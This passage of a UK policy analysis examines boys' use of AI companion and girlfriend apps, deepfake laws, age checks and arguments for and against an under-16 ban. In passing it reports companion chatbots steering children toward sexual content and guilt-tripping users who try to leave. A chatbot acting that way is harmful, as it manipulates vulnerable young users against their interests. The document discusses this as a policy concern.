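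Critics cited by CMS think that even a ban on sexual or romantic chatbots could miss general companion apps, where users create their own characters and may come to depend on them. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality* agrees that the drafting is hard, and recommends starting from a standard on AI that imitates empathy, which the engineering body IEEE published in June 2026. The writer chaired the group that drew up the standard, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but regulators need a test that companies can apply to their own products. One option would be to judge an app by its advertising. Candy AI, for example, would be hard to present as a general assistant because its advertising invited people to create a girlfriend.

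### Fake sexual images

A boy who makes a fake sexual image of a classmate is probably committing a crime. It is illegal in the UK to make, possess or share an indecent image of anyone under 18, including a realistic fake. The boy's age is not a defence once he reaches the age of criminal responsibility, which is 12 in Scotland and 10 in the rest of the UK. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create or request an explicit deepfake of an adult without consent, according to Kingsley Napley (2026). Sharing one was already a crime. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make or supply a nudification app, as the law firm Wiggin explains. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes another offence covering AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse images. The government also wants phones to stop children taking, sharing or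 viewing nude images. Apple and Google offered changes over the summer, but the minister, Lisa Nandy, told MPs on 8 September that these did not go far enough and promised legislation, according to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026).

### Did age checks on pornography push boys towards AI?

Pornography sites have had to check ages since July 2025, and nearly half of the boys in the British survey believed that AI use was growing as sites like these became harder to access. This is plausible, because a 15-year-old who is asked for a face scan on a pornography site may look for something similar elsewhere, and a companion app that asks only for a date of birth is easier to get into.

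But boys were interested in AI partners before the age checks began. Boys told Chambers about their AI girlfriends during the 2024/25 school year, and the ASA's first banned advert for such an app had appeared in a mobile game in July 2024. At most, the checks added to an existing trend.

Most of boys' AI use also has little to do with anything a pornography site offers. In research that Ofcom published in late 2026, 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot in the past six months, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*. More than half of the children who used chatbots used them for homework or hobbies, while 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or someone to talk to. If the 9% also holds for 11- to 17-year-olds, about 7% of that age group had used a chatbot for company (0.09 × 0.81 ≈ 0.07). An estimate that 3% to 5% of boys have an AI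 partner fits within that 7%, but it would mean that a large share of those who used chatbots for company had an AI partner.

Ofcom's 81% is well above the roughly 70% that American surveys suggested for boys of the British sample's ages. Ofcom's group includes 17-year-olds, and use may have grown in the ten months or so between the British survey and the publication of Ofcom's figures. Homework could explain much of that growth, even if no boy had been turned away from a pornography site.

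Some boys will also have got past the checks, so they had no need to switch to AI. The boys' impressions can't show how many switched. A better test would follow one group of boys in Britain and another in a country that introduced no checks, and compare each group's use of companion apps before and after July 2025. If use rose from 4% to 6% in both countries, for example, the British checks probably made little difference.

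The social media ban will provide another chance to look for such a shift. From spring 2027, a 14-year-old will lose access to apps such as TikTok and Snapchat, under the Australian model described in DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026). He will still be able to use general chatbots, and perhaps companion apps that aren't mainly sexual. He might talk to one of these instead of the friends he used to talk to on Snapchat, or he might equally move to WhatsApp, which the government intends to leave out of the ban. DSIT plans to monitor the ban's effects using surveys about chatbots and data on how young people spend their time online, which could show which of these happens more often.

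### The case for a ban

The age of 16 comes from the social media ban. The government has chosen a minimum age of 18 for sexual chatbot services and none for general ones, so a ban for under-16s would mainly affect companions that are friendly or romantic but not sexual.

Supporters of age limits mostly begin their case with the sexual services. In *Liz Kendall's statement on children and social media*, the then technology secretary told MPs that Britain was becoming the first country to ban chatbots offering sexualised content to under-18s. Autonomy had called for a similar ban in 2025, and for a ban on manipulative design. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, told the consultation that a companion steering a child towards sex can resemble a groomer. DSIT also quotes an account based on a 13-year-old girl's contact with Childline,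 a helpline for children. She had seen far more explicit things online, but said role-playing with a character felt "more real".

That argument is about sex, but other worries would justify a wider ban. In the full consultation, 80% of respondents saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, as did 68% of the 16- to 21-year-olds who answered the children's version. The Royal College of Psychiatrists warned about chatbots that seem human and emotionally responsive. If the danger is that a boy becomes attached to a character, keeping sexual language out of their conversations doesn't remove that danger.

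More than 90% of parents and 66% of young people supported a minimum age for chatbots, but these were people who chose to respond. DSIT's *Summary of evidence document* (2026) warns that poorer families were underrepresented, which is why the government also commissioned a representative survey. Support for a minimum age also doesn't settle whether it should be 13, 16 or 18, or which chatbots it should cover.

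### The case against

The main objection to a broad ban is that it would stop helpful uses of chatbots along with harmful ones. The National Youth Agency told the consultation that chatbots can help young people with special educational needs. It quoted Amelia, a 15-year-old with dyslexia, who said that she would struggle and lose self-esteem without one. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a data policy think tank, made a similar case for chatbots designed to help children learn.

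These are good reasons not to ban ChatGPT for under-16s, and the government has accepted them. But they do not justify letting a 13-year-old have an AI girlfriend, because AI girlfriends are not meant to help with schoolwork. A ban limited to companion apps would not affect Amelia's chatbot.

The harder objection is that some children use a chatbot because they find it difficult to talk to anyone else. If they lose it, they may talk to a friend or a counsellor instead, but they may also talk to nobody. Some respondents told DSIT that children value a non-judgemental and easily reached place to discuss their feelings, and the boys told Male Allies UK much the same. Kendall also said that some therapy apps may have benefits, and she held off banning them while officials looked at the evidence.

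Enforcement is a problem for either side. In the parents' consultation, 59% expected children to try to get round the age limits on social media. A ban could still reduce use, because many boys try a companion out of curiosity and wouldn't bother to borrow an account to do so. But the boys most attached to an AI partner have the strongest reason to get past an age check, and a boy who has lied about his age may be less willing to tell an adult if the chatbot frightens him.

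The evidence of harm is too limited to settle whether under-16s should have access to friendly companions. Keeping under-18s away from sexual ones is easier to justify, because even the objectors quoted here defend chatbots for learning and emotional support, not for sexual role-play with children. For friendly companions, design rules may be a better first step than a ban. For example, a rule against guilt-tripping users who say goodbye would protect a 14-year-old boy even if he had told the app he was 18.
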